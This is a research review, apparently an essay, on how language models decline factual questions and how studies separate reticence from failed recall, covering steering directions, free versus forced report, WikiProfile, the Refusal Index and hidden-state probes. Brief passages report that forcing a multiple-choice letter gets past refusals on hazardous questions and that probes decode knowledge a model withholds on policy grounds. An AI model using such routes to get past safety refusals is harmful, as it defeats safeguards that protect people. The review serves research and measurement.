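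The direction was nearly at right angles to the one for refusing harmful requests, with a mean cosine of 0.087. The result depends partly on the method, because without the removal step the mean was 0.24 and the highest value was 0.78. Du and Hu attribute most of the extra overlap to shared topic and format.

A low cosine might also just show that an undefined cotangent isn't harmful. A better comparison would use a direction for ability declines, since Joad and colleagues found that these differ from safety refusals. Du and Hu could not build one because the models almost never plainly refused impossible questions. Instead, they compared responses that pointed out the problem with responses that ignored it. The resulting direction had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction, so the signal and the behaviour were only partly related.

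Steering experiments support this reading. In Mistral-7B, adding the impossibility direction made the model treat some valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer some impossible questions that it had previously challenged. Among eligible responses, each change was 33 to 44 percentage points more common than when steering in a random direction. The signal can influence the response, but at its natural strength it often doesn't. Results for the other three models were less consistent, and Qwen3-14B showed no clear effect in mathematics. The researchers used language models to help label the responses and did not have a person check every label.

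Instruction tuning did not seem to cause the separation. In six pairs of base and tuned models, the cosine with the safety direction rose by only 0.037 on average. The impossibility signal was already strong in the base models, with a mean AUC of about 0.98.

The effect was weaker when the researchers asked questions about short passages that did not contain the answer. Adding the direction changed behaviour by only 4 to 24 points. They couldn't measure the effect of subtracting it, because the four models almost never declined these questions in the first place.

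### Confidence is a different signal

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether making a model decline when its confidence is low would catch questions that have no answer. He used five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and the SelfAware benchmark, which mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer. His main measure of confidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. He also trained a separate answerability score on the model's hidden state at the end of the question.

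In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for the three groups of questions were as follows, on a standardised scale where 0 is about average:

| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer, and the model got it right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Has an answer, and the model got it wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Has no definite answer | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence was higher for right answers, but about as low for wrong answers as for unanswerable questions. The answerability score identified the unanswerable questions but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other four models showed much the same pattern. Across all five, confidence measures identified answerability with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for hidden states.

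The hidden-state result is weaker than it looks because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from the answerable ones in subject and vocabulary. A simple program that saw only the words of the question reached an AUC of 0.87. Wagner therefore also used CREPE, a collection of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. Word choice was much less predictive there, with an AUC of 0.59. Hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.73, while confidence measures reached only 0.50 to 0.58, little better than chance.

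Asking a model to be more careful did not solve the problem. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound questions, so it was not much better at telling the two apart. When Wagner used the hidden-state score to choose which questions received the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and only 14% of the sound questions. The instruction to reply "I don't know" had a similar drawback for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, where it also lowered the share of right answers.

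### What this means for figures

UK food price inflation in February 2021 has a definite value, even if a model never learned it. In Wagner's terms the question is answerable, so a model that lacks the figure belongs in the second row of the table, where the answerability score is high. That score would not lead the model to decline. Low confidence would be a better warning, if training had taught the model to act on it, as methods like R-Tuning try to do.

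Familiarity is also a poor guide to whether a model has stored a particular rate. "UK", "food prices" and "February 2021" are all common expressions, so a model could recognise them without knowing the rate. If GPT-3.5-turbo worked like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the familiar subject might have suppressed the decline and led it to give a wrong figure, much as Haiku gave a wrong answer about Karpathy's paper, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined. Dates, or requests that seem to need current data, may activate the default to decline more strongly than names do, though this is a guess.

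The closest test in these studies is a smaller experiment by Wagner on capitals, official languages and currencies, which kept the wording of each question fixed and changed only the entity. Measurements from inside two small models identified the unknown cases with an AUC of 0.80 to 1.00, while uncertainty in the output was close to chance, at 0.42 to 0.55. Each test had at most 59 groups of questions, and the experiment covered missing knowledge about entities rather than about one number in a long series.

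Most of the other evidence also concerns names, harmful requests or badly formed questions, and apart from Haiku it comes from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Wagner warns that larger models may be better at judging what they can answer. For a direct test on economic data, researchers could take an open model that has stored the headline inflation rate for one month but not the food price rate, and check whether its "can't answer" features respond to the missing rate or only to the question's wording.

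## How does declining differ from failed recall?

A model can give the UK food inflation rate for February 2021 only if training stored the rate in its parameters, the model retrieves it when asked, and the response includes it. In failed recall, the model doesn't retrieve the stored rate, whereas a reticent model retrieves it but doesn't report it. A user who gets no figure can't tell which happened.

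Examiners have the same problem when a student leaves a question blank. The student may have no answer, or may have the right one in mind but not trust it.

### Free and forced report in human memory

Memory researchers distinguish storing information from retrieving it, a distinction that Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, describes as relatively new. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, further distinguished retrieving an answer from reporting it. In their model, a person retrieves the best answer available, estimates how likely it is to be right, and reports it only if that estimate meets a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

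They tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, who took the same test of 60 general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round, called forced report, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. In the second, called free report, they could skip questions. Some students earned one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, counted over a random sample of 15 questions. The others earned one shekel for each right answer but lost ten for each wrong one, counted over every answer they gave.

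Students who wrote their own answers got 47% of the questions right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions and faced the small penalty, they got 38% of all the questions right, but 76% of the answers they gave were right. With the large penalty, 88% of the answers they gave were right.

The students changed only about 1% of their answers between rounds, so when they skipped a question, they were nearly always holding back an answer they had already given. With the small penalty, they held back about a fifth of their right answers. In the free round alone, those skipped questions would have looked like gaps in the students' knowledge.

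A second experiment showed how much free report depends on people's ability to judge their own answers. Koriat and Goldsmith gave thirty students a set of deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney, and a set of ordinary questions that was about equally hard. Under forced report, the students got 12% of the deceptive questions and 11% of the ordinary ones right. When they could skip questions, 63% of the answers they gave to the ordinary set were right, but only 21% of those to the deceptive set, because they could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones on the deceptive questions.

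Forced report removes the option to skip, but it does not measure what is stored in memory. Someone who can't think of "Canberra" may still pick it from a list. In the first experiment, other students took the test with five options per question and got 64% right under forced report. If they had known only as much as the students who wrote their own answers, and had guessed blindly at the rest, they would have scored about 57%. Some of the difference may come from answers they could recognise but not recall, and some from ruling out unlikely options.

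### Where the comparison with models stops

A model may begin to decline without having retrieved a candidate answer, whereas Koriat and Goldsmith assume that a person has an answer in mind before deciding whether to give it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, Lindsey and colleagues traced this to a default response and an unfamiliar name, not to doubt about any particular sport.

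Retrieval and reporting also seem harder to separate in a model, since Ferrando and colleagues found a signal for unfamiliar names that both led the model to decline and interfered with recall.

Because the students' answers hardly changed, Koriat and Goldsmith could treat a forced answer as the one the student later held back. A tester can't assume this of a model, because telling it to answer changes the prompt, which may affect what the model retrieves as well as whether it declines. If the output is partly random, even the same prompt can produce different answers.

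In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues compare failed recall in models to having a word on the tip of the tongue. They do not claim that models have human-like cognitive processes, and do not need to, because they define storage and recall entirely by what a model can produce in different contexts.

### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions. Its instructions ruled out answers that were easy to guess or likely to change over time. The researchers discarded a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions was unclear or had more than one answer. They also checked by hand the facts that were hardest for leading models.

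Each fact has ten questions. For the venue of Oasis's first gig, they work as follows:

- Two questions test storage. They give the model the Wikipedia passage about Oasis up to the point where it names the Boardwalk club. One asks the model to complete the last sentence, and the other replaces that sentence with a question.
- Four questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask in different words where Oasis first played. The other two reverse the fact and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
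- Four more questions are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions, with four options each.

Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, both with and without "thinking", which means that the model works through intermediate steps before its final answer. They collected eight responses per question each time, about 4.5 million in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other". A question's grade is the share of correct responses among those that were either correct or incorrect:

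*g(q)* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

Here *c* is the number of correct responses to question *q*, and *i* is the number of incorrect ones. The two main definitions follow from this grade:

- A fact is encoded if ∃ *q* ∈ *E* such that *g(q)* > 0.5. *E* is the pair of questions that include the passage, so the model has to pass at least one of them.
- A fact is known if ∀ *q* ∈ *Q*, *g(q)* > 0.5. *Q* is the set of four questions without the passage, and the model has to pass them all.

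The researchers treat one success in a familiar context as enough to show that the model has stored a fact, but they expect a model that knows the fact to be able to give it however the question is worded. They always test storage with the model's thinking turned off, because a model that thinks might work out an answer it had never stored.

These tests sort the facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for each model. Gemma 3 27B is a smaller Google model.

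| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Can't name the Boardwalk even with the passage, and doesn't pass all four questions even with thinking | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Names the Boardwalk with the passage, but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
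| Recall with thinking | Names the Boardwalk with the passage, but passes all four questions only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Direct recall | Names the Boardwalk with the passage and passes all four questions without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't name the Boardwalk with the passage, but passes all four questions with thinking, perhaps by an educated guess | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

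GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. In their August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains in accuracy may come more from better use of what models have already stored than from larger models or more data.

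The high storage rates apply to facts from Wikipedia, which is probably one of the easiest sources for a model to learn from. They are weak evidence about figures that appear only in a statistical table.

The size of the recall gap also depends partly on the definitions, since a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. For about half of the encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall without thinking, it failed only the reversed questions. For example, it could reliably say where Oasis first played and still count as not knowing the fact, because it couldn't name Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk. The researchers reached the same main conclusions with thresholds stricter and looser than 0.5, but they still required a model to pass all four questions.

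### Which stored facts are hard to recall

The results for GPT-5 show how much rarity and question direction matter. The percentages below are shares of the facts the model had stored. In the first two rows, the model had to pass all four questions about a fact, and in the last two, it had to pass both questions in the direction listed.

| Stored facts | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with or without thinking |
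|---|---|---|
| From the most-viewed fifth of pages | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| From the least-viewed fifth of pages | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Asked in the same direction as the passage | 83.0% | 95.0% |
| Asked in reverse | 74.0% | 93.0% |

GPT-5 had stored 91% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 98% of those from the most-viewed, but the gap in recall between the two groups was about 25 percentage points. Earlier researchers usually took poor performance on rare facts to mean that a model had not stored them. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data, and the researchers who reported these figures expect a more direct measure to show even stronger effects.

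A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. This known difficulty with reversed questions is called the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues argue that the model has stored the link but can't use it in the other direction, because the difficulty largely disappears in multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 reliably chose the right answer for 91% of stored facts when the question was reversed, and for 86% when it was not.

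This is reasonable evidence for failed recall, but choosing from a list can take less knowledge than producing an answer. One example in the paper asks which band a bassist formed with three former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the options. A model could rule out that option from the question alone. If reversed questions tend to have options that are easier to rule out, this could explain part of the result.

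*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that reveals less of the answer, supplying only the first token (a fragment of text) and leaving the model to produce the rest. To check that not just any hint works, the test compares the correct first token with incorrect ones that begin the same type of answer and were equally likely beforehand. The method would need care with figures, since the first token of "0.7%" may already reveal much of the answer.

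Question direction could also matter for inflation rates. A sentence such as "prices rose by 0.7% in the year to February 2021" puts the figure before the date, so a user who gives the date and asks for the figure reverses the order of the text. WikiProfile does not test this for inflation rates, but the reversed order is one reason a model could fail to recall a figure that appeared many times in its training data.

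Whether questions closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing or were more conversational had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. But neither version invited the model to guess or told it to admit ignorance, and such instructions are the changes most likely to affect whether a model declines.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In models designed to use it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. If thinking worked mainly by deriving answers from other knowledge, the difference might be smaller. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model without a given fact may also lack the related facts needed to derive it, but they think better recall is the simpler explanation because the questions don't require several steps of reasoning.

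When a model declines without thinking first, it might therefore have produced the figure with more computation.

### What the study leaves out

WikiProfile provides much less information about reticence, because it classes "I don't know" as "other" and leaves declines out of a question's grade. If a model declines seven times to say where Oasis first played and names the Boardwalk once, its grade is 1 out of 1, the same as if it had named the Boardwalk all eight times. If it declines every time on both versions of the question, the researchers exclude the fact from that model's results.

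This is a sensible way to measure recall, since it keeps most declines from counting as failed attempts. Calderon and colleagues found that it had little effect on their results, because "other" and partially correct responses together made up less than 5% of the total. About 2.4% of the 4,160 responses they sampled to check the grading were "other", and only some of those would have been declines.

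But the models may be reticent more often than that low rate suggests. When they answered without thinking, the prompt for these questions was "Respond only with the answer to the question". A model could still reply "I don't know", so this was not quite forced report, but the instruction left little room for a disclaimer about real-time data. The earlier experiments with Llama-3-8B showed that one extra sentence in a prompt can greatly change how often a model declines. In an ordinary chat, GPT-5 might decline some of the same questions, including ones that WikiProfile counts as direct recall.

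Vague answers are mostly excluded as well. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) point out that people control what they report both by withholding answers and by choosing how precise to be. A model that answers "under 1%" when it could have said "0.7%" does something similar. The grading instructions for WikiProfile give the example of a paper with 120,000 citations. The answer "100k" is graded "incorrect", but "around 100k" is graded "other" because it neither confirms nor contradicts the true figure. A model that gives approximate answers could therefore avoid being marked wrong, but the grade would not show whether it could have given the exact figure.

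Only 2.8% of the benchmark's answers, or about 60 facts, are numerical values, and roughly another 5% are dates. The overall results could therefore look much the same even if models were far worse at recalling numbers, or far more likely to decline when asked for them.

### Why a single score hides the difference

Koriat and Goldsmith (1998) asked whether people's skill at judging their own answers should affect their scores on tests of knowledge, and what exactly such tests are meant to measure. The same question applies to any benchmark that records each response only as "correct" or "not correct". Leaving lucky guesses aside, a model's score is the product of three probabilities:

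P(correct) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(reported, if retrieved)

Very different models can have the same product, as these three invented ones do:

| Model | Facts stored | Stored facts retrieved | Retrieved facts reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 95% | 100% | 62% |
| B | 95% | 65% | 100% | 62% |
| C | 95% | 95% | 69% | 62% |

Model A hasn't learned enough facts, so its developer would probably need more training data or a larger model. Model B has learned them but often can't retrieve them, and letting it think before answering might help. Model C can already retrieve 90% of the facts, so a different prompt or a lower threshold for answering might be enough to raise its score. Someone who saw only the 62% score might conclude that all three models had the same gaps in their knowledge.

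WikiProfile's method would distinguish A from B, because B would complete many passages about facts it couldn't recall. It would not reliably identify C, because C's declines would either go ungraded or be suppressed by the instruction to give only the answer.

Counting declines separately from wrong answers would help, but it would not be enough to distinguish declining from failed recall. If model B had learned to say "I don't know" whenever retrieval failed, it would decline about as often as model C. Both would have stored the same share of facts, and they could give identical responses to a given question. To tell them apart, a tester would have to find out what each model would have answered if it could not decline.

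## What happens when declined questions must be answered?

The most direct way to find out what a model would have answered is to ask again without letting it decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this in two passes. The model may decline questions in the free pass, then gets only those questions again in the forced pass and must answer them. Koriat and Goldsmith used the opposite order, making their students answer every question before letting them skip any.

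### The two-pass test

Both prompts contain ten sample questions with responses. In the free pass, some sample responses can be "UNANSWERED", and the prompt includes an instruction on how cautious to be. In the forced pass, every sample question has an answer, and the instruction is to always answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grades the answers.

Some models may decline even in the forced pass, and the test counts those responses as wrong. This makes the original decline look justified even if the model could have answered correctly. Pan and colleagues report that most models rarely do this, but it is still better to count these cases separately.

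Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions. When it may decline, it answers 420 correctly and 280 wrongly, and declines the other 300. When it has to answer those 300, it gets 60 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the free pass | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Declined, then answered in the forced pass | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

So the model withheld a correct answer in 20% of its declines and avoided giving the user a wrong one in the other 240. It would score 42% on a test that allowed declines and 48% on one that required an answer.

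The table also shows whether the model tended to decline the questions it would have got wrong. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 60% right. If it had declined at random, it would also have got about 60% of the declined questions right when required to answer them, or about 180. It got only 60 right, so it tended to decline harder questions. But it also gave wrong answers to 280 questions it could have declined.

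### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues express this tendency as a single number, the Refusal Index. Each question has a probability that the model declines it and a probability that the model gets it wrong when it has to answer. The index is the rank correlation between the two:

Refusal Index = corr(rank of *P*(decline), rank of *P*(error))

The index equals 1 if ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. A negative index would mean that the model tends to decline the questions it would get right.

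A tester who runs each pass once sees only whether the model declined and whether it was right, not these probabilities, so the index has to be calculated from the four counts in the table. The method assumes that every question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly it invites a decline and one for how hard it is. The model declines when the first score passes a cut-off and answers wrongly when the second passes another. The cut-offs are set to match the observed shares, with 30% of the questions above the one for declining and 52% above the one for errors.

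The last quantity to estimate is the correlation between the two scores. If the scores were unrelated, about 156 questions would be both declined and wrong, which is 30% of the 520 errors. If they were perfectly correlated, all 300 declined questions would be wrong. The actual number is 240, so the correlation is between 0 and 1, and the estimate is the value that makes the four counts most likely.

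In symbols, the decline score *Z*ᴿ and the difficulty score *Z*ᵂ each follow a standard bell curve, and ρ is their correlation. If *r* is the share of questions declined and μ the share wrong, the cut-offs are

τᴿ = Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*) and τᵂ = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. The expected share of questions both declined and wrong is

*p*(ρ) = P(*Z*ᴿ > τᴿ and *Z*ᵂ > τᵂ)

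The other three shares follow by subtraction. The estimate of ρ is the value that maximises Σ *n* log *p*, where the sum runs over the four cells, *n* is the count in each cell and *p* its expected share. A standard formula then converts ρ into a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

In the example, *r* is 0.30 and μ is 0.52, so the cut-offs are 0.52 and −0.05. A correlation of about 0.585 reproduces the observed 24% of questions in the "declined and wrong" cell, and it converts to an index of about 0.57.

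If the model had got 180 of the declined questions right, the index would be 0. If it had got none right, the index would be 1, even though the model would have given 280 wrong answers in the free pass. The index depends on which questions a model declines, so a model can score 1 and still decline far too few.

### What the index shows about real models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. Two were SimpleQA and a set of questions generated from Wikipedia. The other three supplied a passage that lacked the answer, contradicted itself or supported something false.

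They first used four versions of the free-pass prompt to test whether the index stays stable when a model becomes more cautious. The boldest version had no "UNANSWERED" among its ten sample responses, and the most cautious had six. For five open models on SimpleQA, the standard deviation across the four prompts averaged 39% of the mean for the share of questions declined and 31% for the share answered correctly, but only 9% for the index. Like raising Koriat and Goldsmith's threshold, using a more cautious prompt makes a model decline more questions without much changing which ones it would decline first.

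Gemma-3-12B was less stable, at 23%. Its published index of 0.25 is outside its 95% confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.19), so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong.

The assumption about bell curves is harder to check. Pan and colleagues compared the bell curve with three other shapes and found that it fitted best on average. This is weak support, because once both cut-offs are fixed, only one number in the four counts is left to explain, and the bell-curve model can always match it exactly by adjusting ρ. The stability across prompts is better evidence, because roughly the same ρ had to fit several different tables.

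These are some of the results on SimpleQA. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced most of them.

| Model | Right in the free pass | Declined | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 |

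No model's index came close to 1. Flash-Lite declined 41% of the questions, but its selection was little better than random. Qwen3-32B's index was 0.34 with or without thinking.

Pan and colleagues found that a model's family predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index. The two Claude models and most of the Qwen models did better than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. Pan and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods and data matter more here than scale.

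That is plausible, but most families had only two models in the test, and Qwen3-235B did not fit its family's pattern. The accuracy measure is also awkward because it is the share of questions answered correctly in the free pass, which falls when a model declines often. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 9% largely because it attempted only 15% of the questions. A comparison with accuracy in the forced pass would be fairer.

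The paper does not report how often the forced answers were right, which is what someone looking for hidden facts would most like to know. Running the same equations backwards from the published rates and index suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 would have got about a fifth of its declined questions right, and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 7%. These estimates start from rounded numbers and rely on the bell-curve assumption, so they could easily be off by several points. But they show that two models with the same index can differ a good deal in how many declined questions they would have answered correctly. A tester who wants to know what a model has learned should publish all four counts, not just the index.

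The index also varied with the supplied passages. Across five models, it averaged 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions, but 0.32 when the passage lacked the answer and 0.24 when the passage contradicted itself. A model that searches before answering may therefore be worse at judging when to decline.

### Is the forced answer the one the model held back?

An instruction to answer changes the prompt and may change what the model retrieves. To check this, Pan and colleagues compared the two prompts on questions the model had answered under both. More than 90% of the time, the two answers were either both right or both wrong.

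This agreement is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out the declined questions, which are the ones that matter. High agreement can also arise by chance when a model is nearly always wrong. Two unrelated sets of answers, each wrong nine times in ten, would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used Koriat and Goldsmith's order instead. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions, had each model answer every one, and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option for declining. They measured confidence before offering this fifth option, so the option could not have influenced the measurement.

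In the four models analyzed, confidence in the forced answer was a good predictor of which questions the model would decline. Its effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the alternatives tested, including the question's topic and wording. Adding a "high confidence" direction to Gemma 3 27B's hidden states made it decline less often, and subtracting the direction made it decline more often.

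Wagner's results left open whether models act on low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment suggests that they do, at least when the prompt includes declining as an option. But the prompt also encouraged declining. It warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one, and told the model that it was better to be safe. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

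Policy refusals, by contrast, reveal almost nothing about whether the model has the fact. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), models that had to pick a letter were about as accurate on hazardous questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on those they never refused.

### Lucky guesses and near misses

A right answer in the forced pass can also be a lucky guess, especially on multiple-choice questions. With four options per question, a model that guessed blindly on 300 declined questions would get about 75 right, so the 60 correct answers in the worked example would be no evidence of hidden knowledge. On open questions that ask for a person's name, blind guesses almost never succeed, so 60 correct answers would be hard to explain without some knowledge.

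Inflation rates fall between the two. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that a certain rate was always between −1.0% and 1.0%. That range contains 21 values to one decimal place, so guessing evenly among them would give the exact rate about 5% of the time, or roughly 14 times in 300. A tester who also accepted answers within 0.1 percentage points would count up to 43 of the 300 as correct. A model that favoured the more common values would do better.

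Pan and colleagues require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so GPT-3.5-turbo's near miss for July 2021 would count as wrong. This rules out most estimates, but it also rules out figures that the model stored slightly wrongly or took from an earlier estimate or a related index.

Repeating the question in new chats would expose some lucky guesses, because a guessed figure is likely to change. But a model can give the same wrong figure every time, as with R-Tuning's repeated questions.

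### Asking a thousand times

Repeated sampling takes this further by collecting many answers to the same question and checking whether the right one ever appears. Pan and colleagues used a version of this to check their index, asking each question 100 times and recording how often the model declined. Models that were better at declining by this measure also tended to have a higher index, with a correlation of 0.85. However, the sampling took 50 times as many responses as two full passes.

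Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled on a much larger scale. They gave three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, roughly 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. They chose these subjects because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For every question, they collected each model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples.

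The most likely answer was right 21% of the time, but the correct answer appeared among the samples for about 44% of the questions. A model that lists enough record labels will eventually name the right one, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models knew all of these answers. Gekhman and colleagues point out that such successes may be guesses.

Sampling can also miss knowledge that a model has. For the other 56% of questions, a thousand attempts produced no correct answer. The researchers then supplied the correct answer and tested whether they could identify it as correct from the model's hidden states.

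To do this they trained a probe, a simple program that takes the hidden state from a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. They compared its scores with two measures based on the model's output. One was the probability that the model would produce the answer, and the other was the probability that it would call the answer correct when asked. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

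*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. The paper lists two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs in the right order |
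|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 8 of 8 |

Across all the questions, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based measure. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

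The 9% is the most surprising result. The way the researchers trained the probe makes it improbable that it simply learned to favour likely answers. Their examples of right answers were ones the model produced by default, and their wrong answers came from highly random sampling. A probe that had only learned to spot likely answers would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom.

Weaker cues may still have helped. For example, a Portuguese author's name may fit a book with a Portuguese title better than the model's wrong guesses do, even if the model never stored who wrote the book. The probe is also shown the right answer, so this test is less demanding than the one Calderon and colleagues used for encoded facts.

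The study is mostly about answers that models fail to produce, not ones they decline to give. All three models were told to answer, although Llama and Mistral could reply "None" if they couldn't. One forced answer may be enough to get a fact from a reticent model, but for the Volvo question, even a thousand didn't produce "Volvo Buses", the full name in the answer key.

### Reading figures from hidden states

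A probe can also be trained to output a number, which is closer to the problem of missing economic statistics. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tried this in *Revealing economic facts*, a preliminary Bank of England paper, using regional data from the US, the UK and the EU and the accounts of US companies. They gave their main model, Llama 3 8B, the beginning of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded both the number it wrote and its hidden state at the last word.

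The prompt's wording greatly affected how often the model answered. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence, the model gave a number for every statistic in every US county. When the prompt instead contained five sample questions with answers, it gave a number for only 20% of counties when asked about mortgages at least 90 days overdue. An unfinished sentence is therefore a simple way to force an answer without mentioning declines.

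The economists then trained a linear model to predict each statistic from the hidden states. They tested it on counties in states it had not seen in training, so it could not copy the values of neighbouring counties. The table gives the rank correlation with the official values, where 1 means the order is perfect.

| Statistic | Probe on hidden states | Number the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
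| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| County GDP per person | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| County mortgages 90 or more days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Company total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Company cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Company price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The written numbers did as well as the probe on common statistics, but the probe usually did much better on rarer ones, such as businesses per person, where the written numbers were nearly useless. Fifty known values were enough to train a probe that beat the written numbers on nearly all the statistics.

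Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". That is fair if knowing includes a general sense of which counties are poor or rural, but it does not mean that the model stored each county's overdue mortgage rate. The economists describe a model that never saw the exact figure but can estimate it from broader knowledge. Their results also point towards estimation. The probe's predictions followed the true values without reproducing them exactly. For most of the company statistics, the hidden state from the company's name alone worked as well as the one from the full sentence. A probe trained only on state-level figures could also estimate many county figures.

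The score in the table is a rank correlation, so it doesn't require exact values either. If every estimate were half the true rate, the score would still be 1. A good ordering may be enough for filling gaps in a dataset, but rank correlation is far too weak a test of whether a model has memorised a figure.

Written answers can also be estimates, and a model's intermediate steps can show this. The economists asked QwQ-32B, a thinking model from Alibaba, about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey. It started from an assumed national average and adjusted for the county's economic troubles. It gave that average as 3% to 4% at one point and about 1.8% at another. The resulting answer was clearly not a stored county figure. QwQ used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, against 8 for a similar model without this reasoning, and was not consistently more accurate.

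Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that similar probes can predict numbers that a model refuses to state on policy grounds, such as a country's average IQ. However, they had no true values to check these numbers against.

Hidden-state tests also require access to the model's parameters, so they can't be used on GPT-3.5-turbo and most other commercial models. Testers of those models must rely on forced answers, where the best evidence of storage is an exact match that would be hard to reach by estimating. Llama 3 8B wrote the exact population of many US counties, especially large ones, and it could not have worked out those figures to the last digit from a general impression of each county. An inflation rate such as 0.7% has only one significant digit, so a single exact match is weak evidence, and a tester would need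 many months of data and a control for guessing.

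## How do factual benchmarks count a declined answer?

Most factual benchmarks ask each question only once, even if the model declines to answer. Some count a decline as a wrong answer, some exclude it from the score, and some give it a score between those of a wrong and a correct answer. This choice can change which of two models scores higher.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40.

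### Five scores for the same responses

In the formulas below, *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number of declines. The F-score comes from SimpleQA and the index from AA-Omniscience.

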